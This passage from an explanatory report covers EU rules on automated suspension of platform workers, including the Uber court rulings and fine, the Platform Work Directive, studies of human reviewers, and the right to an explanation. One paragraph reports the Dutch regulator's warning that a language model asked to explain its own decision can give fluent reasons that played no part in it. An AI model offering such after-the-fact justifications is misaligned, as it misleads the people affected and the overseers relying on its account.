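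The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not persuaded that Uber's human review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Worker Info Exchange, which brought the case in support of the drivers, quotes the court's reasons. The reviewers worked remotely from Kraków, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted three of the four drivers or let them give their side. Their removal messages lacked specific details of what they had done wrong. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a case summary that misreports the outcome but gives useful detail on the reasoning, adds that there were no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision.

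Those three drivers won, but the fourth, listed in the judgment as the third appellant, lost. Uber had told this driver which behaviour led to the removal and, more importantly, had held a personal interview beforehand, which nobody disputed. The court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible.

The court did not have to decide whether any of the four drivers had committed fraud. Winning under Article 22 therefore does not prove that the drivers are innocent, as Worker Info Exchange says they are, and the interview does not prove that the losing driver was guilty. The ruling also does not mean that any interview counts as enough human involvement. Nobody disputed Uber's statement that the interview had taken place, so the court had little reason to examine how open-minded the interviewer was.

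The company therefore has to show that its reviewers did something. This is sensible, because a driver cannot know what happened in an office in Kraków, but it also made the outcome depend on how much Uber chose to reveal. Its staff may have looked carefully at the three drivers' trips, but Uber did not show that they had.

The drivers' right to an explanation depended on the same finding. The court held that the GDPR right to information about the logic of a decision covers only solely automated decisions, so it ordered Uber to provide that information to the three drivers who had won, but not to the fourth. Uber's failure to comply later cost it €584,000 in penalty payments, according to the App Drivers & Couriers Union. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because software can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision, and he prefers the broader view that Austria's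 data protection authority took in 2020. Under the Amsterdam reading, a company that adds a real reviewer is free of both the prohibition on solely automated decisions and this duty to explain, although the worker may still want to know why the software flagged them.

### The 825-million-euro fine

The court cases concerned a handful of drivers, but in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 over its automated decisions about drivers across Europe. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, took to the French regulator, CNIL. The case passed to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The decision covers conduct from 2018 to 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000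 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The AP's objection was simpler than the appeal court's. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention", so the regulators had no reviewer's contribution to assess. The finding does not cover every kind of removal, and Uber disputes part of it.

| Reason for the action | Temporary deactivation | Permanent deactivation |
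|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | AP: fully automated. Uber: usually brief | Not in the published finding. Uber: always reviewed by a human |
| Low customer ratings | AP: fully automated | AP: fully automated if low ratings persisted. Uber: never automated |

Sterling reported for Reuters (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that the suspicions of fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. GPS can show that a driver took a longer route, but not whether the reason was a closed road or a passenger's request.

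The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, a separate violation under Article 13 of the GDPR, which governs what a company must tell people when it collects their data. The regulators say Uber has since stopped both violations.

News reports differ on Uber's denial that it automates permanent removals. Uber told Reuters that it had never done so. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reported Uber as saying it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which implies that it once did. Both are journalists' paraphrases, so the difference may lie in the wording rather than in Uber's position.

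Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It said that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The fine would be about €6.5 million each if only those drivers were affected, but that count covers one year out of five and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The French complaint alone had 171 complainants, though it also dealt with other matters, such as data transfers, so software may not have suspended all of them. If 2021 was typical, about 630 drivers lost their accounts because of low ratings over the five years, but the pandemic may have made the 2021 number unusually low. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* points out that the AP has not published a total.

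The GDPR requires regulators to consider how many people a violation affected and how badly. The maximum fine, however, depends on the company's turnover. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the 4% ceiling is roughly €1.78 billion. The fine was about 1.85% of turnover, or 46% of the maximum.

Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had made a final decision, so the courts could still reduce or annul the fine. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

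The drivers receive none of the money from the fine. The Swiss group PersonalData.IO, which helped them obtain their data, dates their complaint to 2019 in its press release *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), while CNIL says it received the complaint in 2020. Either way, the regulators took at least six years to rule on the automated decisions. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action for compensation, Sterling reported.

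The ruling also makes it harder to justify quickly suspending drivers who may be dangerous while their cases are reviewed, because the AP objected to temporary blocks as well as permanent ones. A platform can comply by keeping someone on duty to review urgent flags before it blocks anyone. To let software block drivers first, it must qualify for one of the exceptions and have a person who can quickly undo a mistake.

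### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would make the contract exception much easier to use. Article 22 now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and then lists exceptions. The new version would instead list the conditions under which companies may make such decisions. Since the Court of Justice already treats the article as a prohibition, this rewording may matter less than it seems.

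The proposal's important change is that an automated decision could count as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Today, a driver can argue that Uber did not need to automate a suspension because its risk team could have looked at the case first. That argument would no longer be enough. Uber would still have to show that the suspension itself was necessary for the contract, and drivers would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

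The Commission's main argument is legal certainty. Companies can't easily tell when regulators will accept automation as necessary, and for some decisions, such as a small online loan, the customer may also prefer an answer in seconds. The Amsterdam appeal provides a better argument. If reviewers in a distant office merely confirm what the software found, requiring their review adds cost without preventing mistakes. A reviewer who looks at the case later, with the driver's explanation, might catch more mistakes.

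But later review helps only workers who ask for it. PPC Land reports an AP survey in which almost 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in. Workers who do ask lose income while they wait. Platforms also write their own contracts, and could draft terms that make automatic suspension look necessary. A quick automated refusal with a review afterwards may be fair to a loan applicant who can try another bank, but it is much less fair to a courier who has to pay rent on Friday.

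Uber might still have been fined under the new text, even if, as PPC Land suggests, the analysis of its conduct would have been different. The finding on information rests on another article, and PersonalData.IO says drivers had no opportunity to appeal, which would breach the safeguards the proposal keeps.

In August 2026 the Omnibus was still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree to it, and the existing Article 22 applies until it becomes law. Platform workers would still have separate protection under the Platform Work Directive where member states have put it into effect, so the change could matter more to ordinary employees.

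Britain has already relaxed its version. Worker Info Exchange warned in 2023 that a bill before Parliament would remove the protection workers had just used in Amsterdam. That bill lapsed, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change. The Act generally allows solely automated decisions if the company provides safeguards, but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data.

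### Records that would show a person decided

In the Amsterdam appeal, Uber described what its reviewers were supposed to do, but it needed records of what they had done about those particular drivers. The following would help a worker, a lawyer or a judge tell whether a person decided, though a company could produce any one of them without anyone having thought much about the decision.

| Record | What it would show | Why it is not enough alone |
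|---|---|---|
| Times at which the reviewer opened the case and the worker lost access | Whether the review came first | Someone can open a file without reading it |
| Evidence the reviewer consulted besides the flag | Whether there was anything to weigh against the software | It may share the flag's error, like a second selfie from the same camera |
| The worker's account, and the reviewer's answer to it | Whether the worker had a chance to change the outcome | A template can thank someone for a reply and ignore it |
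| Reasons written for this case | Which facts the reviewer relied on | Software can write plausible reasons afterwards |
| The reviewer's training and authority | Whether they were able to disagree | Staff may have a power that managers discourage them from using |
| Earlier cases in which reviewers rejected a flag | Whether disagreement happens in practice | The rejected flags may all have been obvious errors |

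A simple test is to read the file without the software's output. If what remains explains why this worker lost the account, a person probably took part in the decision. A file on the driver whom Uber interviewed would at least include a record of the interview. The software made the decision if all that remains is a name and a click on "confirm".

Review times can show that human review was a sham even if every file looks complete. A reviewer who closes 300 cases in an eight-hour shift spends an average of 96 seconds on each, which is hardly enough time to read a driver's explanation and check it against the trip record.

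The rate at which reviewers agree with the software is harder to interpret. On the invented platform from the previous section, the face check flagged 970 drivers, of whom only 475 were sharing accounts. If reviewers confirm 98% of those flags, they remove 951 people, at least 476 of them innocent, and their review adds almost nothing. But if 98% of the flags had been correct, careful reviewers could have produced the same rate. To tell the two situations apart, the company needs an independent estimate of how many flags are right.

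## Reviewing: how to make human judgment count

Uber lost most of the Amsterdam appeal because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed. The court was applying Article 22 of the GDPR, which does not describe a competent reviewer or set a deadline for checking a case. The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive is more specific.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

Under Article 10(5), a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. The rule protects self-employed workers as well as employees. Unlike Article 22, it has no exceptions for contracts or consent. It also has no exception for short or urgent suspensions, so if a passenger reports a drunk driver at 3 a.m., the platform needs a person on duty to block the account.

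Article 11 gives workers a right to the reasons for a decision and to a review of it, even if software only supported the human who made it. This closes the gap left by the Amsterdam ruling.

| What the platform must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Explain the decision, orally or in writing | Without undue delay |
| Give written reasons for a restriction, suspension, termination or refusal to pay | The day the decision takes effect |
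| Answer a request for review, in writing and with adequate grounds | Two weeks after receiving the request |
| Correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights | Two weeks after adopting the decision |

If the platform cannot correct the decision, it must offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or switching it off.

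The last two deadlines can conflict. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but read literally, the directive requires any correction by 15 March. Courts may decide that the correction period runs from the outcome of the review rather than from the suspension.

Article 10(2) requires platforms to employ enough staff to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their impact. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing it. Article 11 requires platforms to give workers access to a contact person with whom they can discuss the facts and reasons behind a decision. The contact person must also have the necessary competence, training and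 authority, but Article 11 does not protect them from being penalised for doing the job.

These standards do not expressly cover the people who suspend workers or review suspensions. Article 10(5) requires a human being to take the decision to suspend, but does not mention training or authority. Article 11 is titled "Human review", but its paragraph on requests for review requires only a reasoned reply from the platform. A court would probably read the provisions together, since otherwise a platform could use the kind of purely symbolic reviewer whom European regulators already disregard under the GDPR. National legislators could remove the doubt by expressly applying the standards to both groups.

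Data protection authorities enforce these articles as far as they concern personal data, and can fine platforms up to the GDPR maximum.

Some workers fall outside the rules. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, points out that Article 11 excludes people who count as business users under another EU regulation, which has its own complaint procedures. Employees in an ordinary warehouse are not covered, even if their employer uses similar software. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* argues that the problems of platform work justified urgent rules for that sector, but that the risks also exist in other sectors.

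A platform can also cut off someone's work without closing their account. On marketplaces such as Upwork, where clients search for freelancers, a worker who falls in the rankings may stop getting invitations. The directive covers restrictions on access to work, but as Wang explains, there may be no single decision to challenge, and a lack of work may equally be due to falling demand. A reviewer would need dated records of the worker's ranking and of the work available at the time.

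### Four countries met the deadline

Only four member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, had put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had partly complied, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws granting platform workers employment status.

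Germany was among eight countries that had not published a draft law. On 25 September the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, asked the federal government to present a bill, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). France was preparing a draft, but its labour minister had said it would be late. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws.

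On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take them to the Court of Justice if they don't. Simet and Bacciarelli note that in 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

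Drivers get none of that money either, and the delay deprives them of rights. A directive binds governments, and a worker cannot normally enforce it directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it where they can. In most of the EU, a driver suspended by software this month will therefore still depend mainly on Article 22.

### The international convention

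In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted the first global treaty on platform work, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (No. 193). Its rules on removing workers are weaker than the EU's. Under Article 15, a worker can request a written explanation of a significant automated decision that harms their access to work. If the decision suspends, deactivates or terminates them, or withholds their pay, they can also request a review "as appropriate". Governments must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement" in these processes. Article 17 prohibits suspensions and deactivations on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

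The convention therefore allows software to suspend someone first and involve a person only afterwards, if the worker asks. It does not define appropriate involvement. De Stefano (2026) argues in *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* that the reviewer must be a person who can consider the worker's explanation and reverse the outcome, because software that reconsiders a case using the same data and logic is not really reviewing it. De Stefano also reads "unlawful" broadly, to include groundless or arbitrary removals.

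The first argument seems stronger than the second, because it is hard to see why a human should be involved if they could not change anything. But many countries let a company end a contract without giving a good reason, and they may not accept that the word "unlawful" changed this. The negotiating record is of limited help because, as De Stefano explains, the employers' and workers' spokespersons settled both articles behind closed doors. De Stefano, who had drafted a proposed convention for an international trade union confederation, was not a neutral observer.

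The convention binds only countries that ratify it and comes into force a year after the second ratification. No country had ratified it by early November 2026, according to Wang, so it cannot come into force before late 2027.

### The Dutch guidance

In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) opened a consultation on a draft explaining what meaningful human intervention involves under the GDPR. PPC Land reported that the draft required reviewers to have real authority to overrule an algorithm and to use that authority when a case calls for it.

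Organisations that responded to the consultation by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) wanted more legal explanation, practical examples and clear definitions, including of "decision". Several also asked about the document's legal status (AP, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst*, 2025). The AP announced the final version in July 2025 (AP, *Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). The regulator presents the guidance as a practical aid, so a company that departs from it has not automatically broken the law. But a platform that ignores it would be taking a risk, because the AP cites it in its own supervision, for instance in a letter about the tax authority's automated selection of people for checks (AP, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*).

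### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

All these rules assume that a competent person with enough authority will notice when software is wrong. Experiments give that assumption mixed support.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations. Some participants received recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured candidates of a particular race. People chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one, but they followed a biased AI's preference up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor were sometimes swayed by them.

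The result is discouraging, but the researchers had deliberately made the candidates similarly qualified, so participants could not tell from an individual application that the recommendation was wrong. The bias would show up only across many decisions. An Amazon manager who sees a Flex driver's failed deliveries, but not the locked gate that caused them, is in much the same position.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group all civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, so it would be too simple to conclude that people trust computers blindly. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned.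 The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had just made them wary.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of real decisions at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Because of a technical fault, some of the scores they saw were wrong. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow wrong scores than correct ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what the caller said and with the county's records.

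*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. But the combination tended to do better than either alone when people were already better than the AI at the task, which supports the idea that people help when they have something to add. A reviewer who can ring the driver has an advantage over the software that even a well-trained reviewer lacks if they see only its score.

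### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, doubts that requiring human oversight by law is much of a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They often misjudge how good an algorithm's advice is, and may override it in the wrong cases. Green concluded that the policies therefore do harm, because they make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can adopt software that it would otherwise struggle to defend by arguing that a human has the last word. When something goes wrong, the front-line employee gets the blame instead of the people who bought or built the software.

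Green was writing about governments, but the second step fits platforms well. Uber answers criticism of its software by insisting that people make the final decisions, but that assurance mainly protects Uber if those people catch few mistakes.

Green would keep humans involved, but would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

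One reply is that the first step is too pessimistic. The Allegheny staff did catch errors, so oversight can work under some conditions, and a law can require those conditions. The directive tries to do this with its rules on training, authority and protection from punishment. A second, practical reply is that if a legislature drops the requirement for a human decision before it has a better safeguard, platforms will keep the software and stop paying reviewers.

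Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that any particular platform's reviewers are any good. The directive partly meets Green's demand. Before using such software, platforms must assess its risks to data protection and ask workers for their views. At least every two years, they must evaluate, with workers' representatives, how individual automated decisions have affected people. But they do not have to prove beforehand that their reviewers can spot a false flag, so drivers could wait up to two years for a platform to discover that its reviewers can't.

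### What careful review costs

On the invented platform with 50,000 drivers, a face check flagged 970 people, of whom 495 had done nothing wrong. Suppose the company can use careful reviewers, who take ten minutes a case and correct 80% of the false flags, or hurried reviewers, who take two minutes and correct 5%.

| | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Total time for 970 cases | 162 hours | 32 hours |
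| False flags corrected | 396 | 25 |
| Innocent drivers removed | 99 | 470 |

Careful review takes about 129 more hours, or just over three weeks of one person's work, and saves about 371 innocent drivers from removal. That comes to 21 minutes per driver. If a reviewer costs the company €30 an hour, keeping an innocent driver on the app costs about €10, which is less than most drivers would lose in a day off it. But the company pays for a review that mostly prevents losses to the driver.

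The proportion of false flags in this example may not be as extreme as it seems. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli). These are workers' own accounts, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

Careful reviewers will also clear some drivers they shouldn't. If they wrongly clear 10% of the 475 drivers who really do share their accounts, about 48 stay on the road. That may be tolerable when the driver missed a selfie, since the platform can check again next week. It may not be after an allegation of assault, and the company might reasonably keep the driver suspended, preferably with pay, while it investigates further.

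Most of the benefit of a ten-minute review probably comes from what the reviewer does with the extra eight minutes, such as making a video call or checking whether the same phone model has failed for other drivers. A reviewer who spends all ten minutes looking at two dark photographs may do no better than one who glances at them, so ten minutes doesn't guarantee an 80% success rate.

### Signs that review is empty

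Review times for different kinds of case are worth comparing, as well as the average time per case. A mismatched selfie should usually take less time than a disputed complaint about dangerous driving. If both take 40 seconds, the reviewers are probably not reading the complaints. A company can defeat this test by telling staff to leave files open longer, so the times are better evidence of bad review than of good review.

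Override rates near zero are another warning sign. In the example, careful reviewers would reject about 41% of all flags even if they never wrongly cleared anyone, while hurried reviewers would reject under 3%. When Poland introduced software to sort unemployed people into categories of assistance, job centre staff changed its choice in fewer than one case in 100. Staff were formally free to change it, but researchers heard that staff lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors.

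A low rate may only mean that most flags are right, so a company can test its reviewers by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows. Airports test security staff this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A platform could take 50 flags that it has already proved false, remove any trace of the outcome, and put them back in the queue. If the reviewers correct only five, their true success rate on similar cases is probably between 3% and 22%, far below the 80% in the example. The test must not affect the drivers' accounts, and the reviewers should not be able to recognise the planted cases.

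If a reviewer's screen shows a risk score and a button but not the photographs, the trip record or the driver's reply, the reviewer has no basis for disagreeing with the score. Some secrecy is legitimate, such as hiding a passenger's name from the driver, but it does not justify hiding the complaint from the reviewer.

Penalties for disagreeing can be harder to find because companies seldom write them down. A reviewer might have to fill in a form and get a supervisor's signature to clear a driver, but need only one click to confirm a removal. A target of 200 cases a day has a similar effect if clearing someone takes longer. An extra step doesn't always stop reviewers from disagreeing, since the Allegheny staff overrode wrong scores despite needing approval. But if a reviewer reinstates a driver who later hurts a passenger, people at the company will want to know who approved it, whereas they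 may never find out that a reviewer removed an innocent driver. The directive forbids platforms to punish reviewers for doing their job, but it cannot easily protect a reviewer whose temporary contract the company doesn't renew.

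## Telling the worker: notice, reasons and evidence

Even a careful reviewer may not know about a locked gate or a faulty camera. The worker often does, but can mention it only if the company explains what it thinks happened. WageIndicator reports that Uber accused six drivers in Britain of "having engaged in fraud or activities that may otherwise harm Uber". The drivers could not tell from this whether Uber was accusing them of fraud or something else, or on which trip, so an innocent driver could do little more than deny it.

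### A notice the worker can answer

To answer an accusation, a worker needs to know the rule, the incident, the evidence, the part that software played, and how to reply. The software's part affects what the worker should argue. Kumar and Narayanan found that Indian gig workers believed people were making decisions that software made. A courier who knows that software compared their photographs can point out that it was dark, rather than defending their honesty as they would if they thought a manager had studied the photographs.

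Suppose a courier on the invented platform gets this message: "We have deactivated your account because of a policy violation." It does not even identify the policy. The platform could have written this instead:

| What the courier needs | Rewritten notice |
|---|---|
| The rule | "Section 4 of your contract forbids you to let anyone else use your account." |
| The incident | "On Tuesday 3 November, at 6:12 and 6:15 a.m., someone took two selfies in your app that did not match your profile photograph." |
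| The evidence | "We attach all three photographs. We have no other evidence that anyone else used your account." |
| The software's part | "Face-recognition software flagged the selfies. Maria, who can overrule it, looked at the photographs at 6:30 and suspended your account until we hear from you." |
| How to reply | "Call Maria on this number before 10 p.m. today and show your face and your licence on video. If they match, she will restore your account during the call. You can also reply in writing by 17 November, and a different person will decide." |

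With the longer notice, the courier can open the selfies and see that both are nearly black. The company also has to state its evidence in writing, and a manager who must type "we have no other evidence" may well decide to make the video call before suspending anyone.

If a worker is accused of poor performance, the notice should list the deliveries that counted against them. Amazon told Stephen Normandin, the Flex driver in Phoenix, only that his standing had fallen too low. With dates and addresses, he could have matched the failures to the locked apartment complexes and to his calls to driver support. Some laws also require a notice period so that the worker can reply while still earning.

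### What the GDPR requires

In the European Union, Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require some of this. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union judgment about a refused phone contract, explains how the articles relate to one another. Article 13 covers data that a company collects from the worker, such as selfies. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a passenger's complaint, and data the company generates, such as a fraud score. Under both articles, a company that makes solely automated decisions must tell people so without being asked. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people request the same information, along with a copy of their personal data.

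The company has a month to answer a request, or up to three if the case is complex, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). That is too slow for many suspended workers. If a platform allows ten days for an appeal, as Amazon did when it removed Normandin, the evidence could arrive weeks after the appeal deadline.

Scholars disagreed for years about whether these articles gave people a right to an explanation or only a "limited right to information", as Oxford Law Blogs (2018) described one side's view. The articles on automated decisions do not contain the word "explanation". It appears in the GDPR's introductory recitals, which are not binding by themselves.

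The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained its assessment properly, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what an explanation had to contain.

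The judges held that she had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result it had produced for her. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her data were used. Handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, and the system's complexity is no excuse. They suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

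When software removes a driver over low ratings, such an explanation might be that an average of 4.6 instead of 4.4 would have kept the account open. This works less well for fraud. If the platform tells a driver that it would not have flagged two logins had they been closer together, a guilty driver learns how to avoid the next flag. An innocent driver still doesn't know where the second login came from, and needs the time, place and device of each login. The Court pointed out that a separate part of Article 15 gives people access to their personal data so that they can check it.

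Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that it could keep the rest of its method secret. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies if the information includes other people's personal data. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow this, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

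The procedure is sensible but too slow for a courier. The Court ruled more than five years after the Austrian judgment in CK's favour. Like the Amsterdam rulings, its ruling was limited to solely automated decisions.

### What the drivers got from Uber and Ola

Judges in Amsterdam had heard similar arguments about secrecy in the drivers' cases. Ten Uber drivers had asked the company for their data, according to BDK Advokati's *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access*. They thought the digital files they received revealed too little. In March 2021 the District Court mostly sided with Uber. Ola's drivers also failed to get much of what they wanted, but Eurofound's *District Court of Amsterdam Ola does not need to provide further information* reports that Ola did have to disclose anonymised passenger ratings and the information behind two of its driver profiles, a "fraud probability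 score" and an "earning profile".

The Court of Appeal went much further in April 2023. According to the App Drivers & Couriers Union, it ordered Uber to give the removed drivers the factors behind the decision and their weights at an aggregate level, with enough information to understand why they had lost their accounts. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reported that, in the related cases, Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data to set pay and allocate trips, and Ola had to explain how it used its fraud scores and earnings profiles to allocate work. The court also held that a PDF was not a "structured, common, and machine-readable form". A driver who wants to compare thousands of trips needs a file that a spreadsheet can read.

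Both companies had argued that explaining these decisions would expose trade secrets. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (2023) mentions that they also argued it would undermine the security of their platforms. (Despite that title, the rulings were about data, not employment status.) According to TaxiPoint, the court considered the secrecy disproportionate to the harm that unexplained removals and penalties did to drivers. WageIndicator describes the finding about the removals more narrowly, saying Uber had not shown that it needed to withhold everything to protect its secrets. On that reading, a company may still withhold a particular detail if it can justify doing so. Uber said the rulings concerned only a few drivers in very specific circumstances.

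When the District Court reviewed Uber's compliance six months later, it found that the company had sufficiently explained the removal of one driver but not of two others, from Britain and Portugal, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*. Uber had told those two more about its human review, which the appeal court had already found to be little more than symbolic, but nothing about the factors its software had used. The company again argued that the decisions had not been automated.

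The court ordered Uber to pay the drivers €584,000, a penalty of €4,000 a day for 146 days, and let the daily penalty continue until the company complied. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business model, and thought the penalty was high enough to make it comply. A full year of the penalty would cost Uber €1.46 million, which is about 17 minutes of revenue at its 2025 rate.

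Regulators later imposed larger penalties. According to CNIL, the Dutch regulator (AP) fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, after the same French complaint that led to the €825 million fine in 2026. PPC Land reports that the earlier case also involved obstructed requests for data, and that Uber is still contesting the €10 million fine. The AP has not published how much of the 2026 fine was for failing to inform drivers.

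The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has since dealt with secrecy in a social media case. X restricted a user's account in October 2023 without telling him, and he found out from other people. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) explains that trade secrets do not give a company an unlimited right to refuse such a user's data request.

### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026 the AP published a 31-page draft on explaining automated decisions. It planned to issue the final version later that year, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

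The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidelines distinguish between general and specific explanations, as Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes. For a platform, this means every driver should learn in advance what kinds of data the software uses and roughly how much each factor counts. A driver removed by the software could then ask for the data it used in that case, the weight of each factor, any intermediate scores, and how these led to the result. The authority suggests giving a short summary first, with further detail a click away.

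The AP's draft also asks companies to use plain wording and, citing an Amsterdam judgment, warns them against words such as "may", "could" and "possibly". PPC Land quotes its example of a bad explanation, "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". The AP would instead tell the applicant that the size of the requested loan was the most important factor. That is much more useful to a loan applicant, who can ask for less. But a driver accused of misconduct can't reply if told only that "login locations" were the most important factor, so in misconduct cases the summary itself should describe the incident.

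A good explanation can reveal unlawful treatment as well as mistakes. The AP describes a Finnish man whose loan application was rejected by a lender's software. When he asked why, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

Some software may be impossible to explain well enough. Techniques exist for estimating how much each factor contributed to a result, but the AP cites research that found none of them complete enough for a person to check the decision. It sees no adequate technique for the most opaque models, and it expects organisations to work out whether they can meet their duty to explain a model before they use it. Face recognition may be less of a problem, because a platform can show the courier the two photographs even though it can't easily explain why a neural network gave them a low similarity score.

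The AP also rejects the shortcut of asking a language model to explain its own decision. A model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 may add that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer but doesn't show how the model arrived at it. A platform that used a language model to remove drivers could likewise produce fluent reasons that played no part in the removal.

Companies may limit an explanation to protect a trade secret or stop people from gaming the system, but the AP would not let them withhold it altogether. They would need to identify a concrete risk, tell the person that they have left something out and why, and mention the right to complain to the AP or go to court.

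### Would better reasons help cheats and expose passengers?

Platforms have a serious argument for vague notices. If they explain how they caught someone, others can learn to avoid detection, and if they describe a complaint, the driver may work out who made it. A vague notice harms an innocent driver, but an angry driver who turns up at a passenger's door may do far more harm.

How strong the argument is depends on the detail in question.

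| Detail | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Times and places of two suspicious logins | The driver | Someone who shared the account probably knows them already, and an innocent driver needs them |
| The exact speed of travel at which the software flags two logins | A neutral reviewer | It would show cheats how to space their logins |
| What the passenger says the driver did | The driver, in paraphrase | Nobody can answer an unknown accusation |
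| The passenger's name, phone number and address | The company, and a reviewer who needs to contact the passenger | The driver can answer without them |
| The passenger's original message or recording | A neutral reviewer, if the paraphrase is in dispute | The wording or voice could identify the passenger |

Organised fraud is harder to deal with. Someone who rents out 300 accounts can collect the notices, compare the login times and distances, and estimate the threshold from the least suspicious pair of logins that the platform flagged. Detailed notices would help this person even if each one contained only facts about a single account. But they already know how the renters used each account and which accounts the platform suspended, so vague notices conceal less than they seem to. The platform can also change its threshold from time to time, or ask for unannounced video calls.

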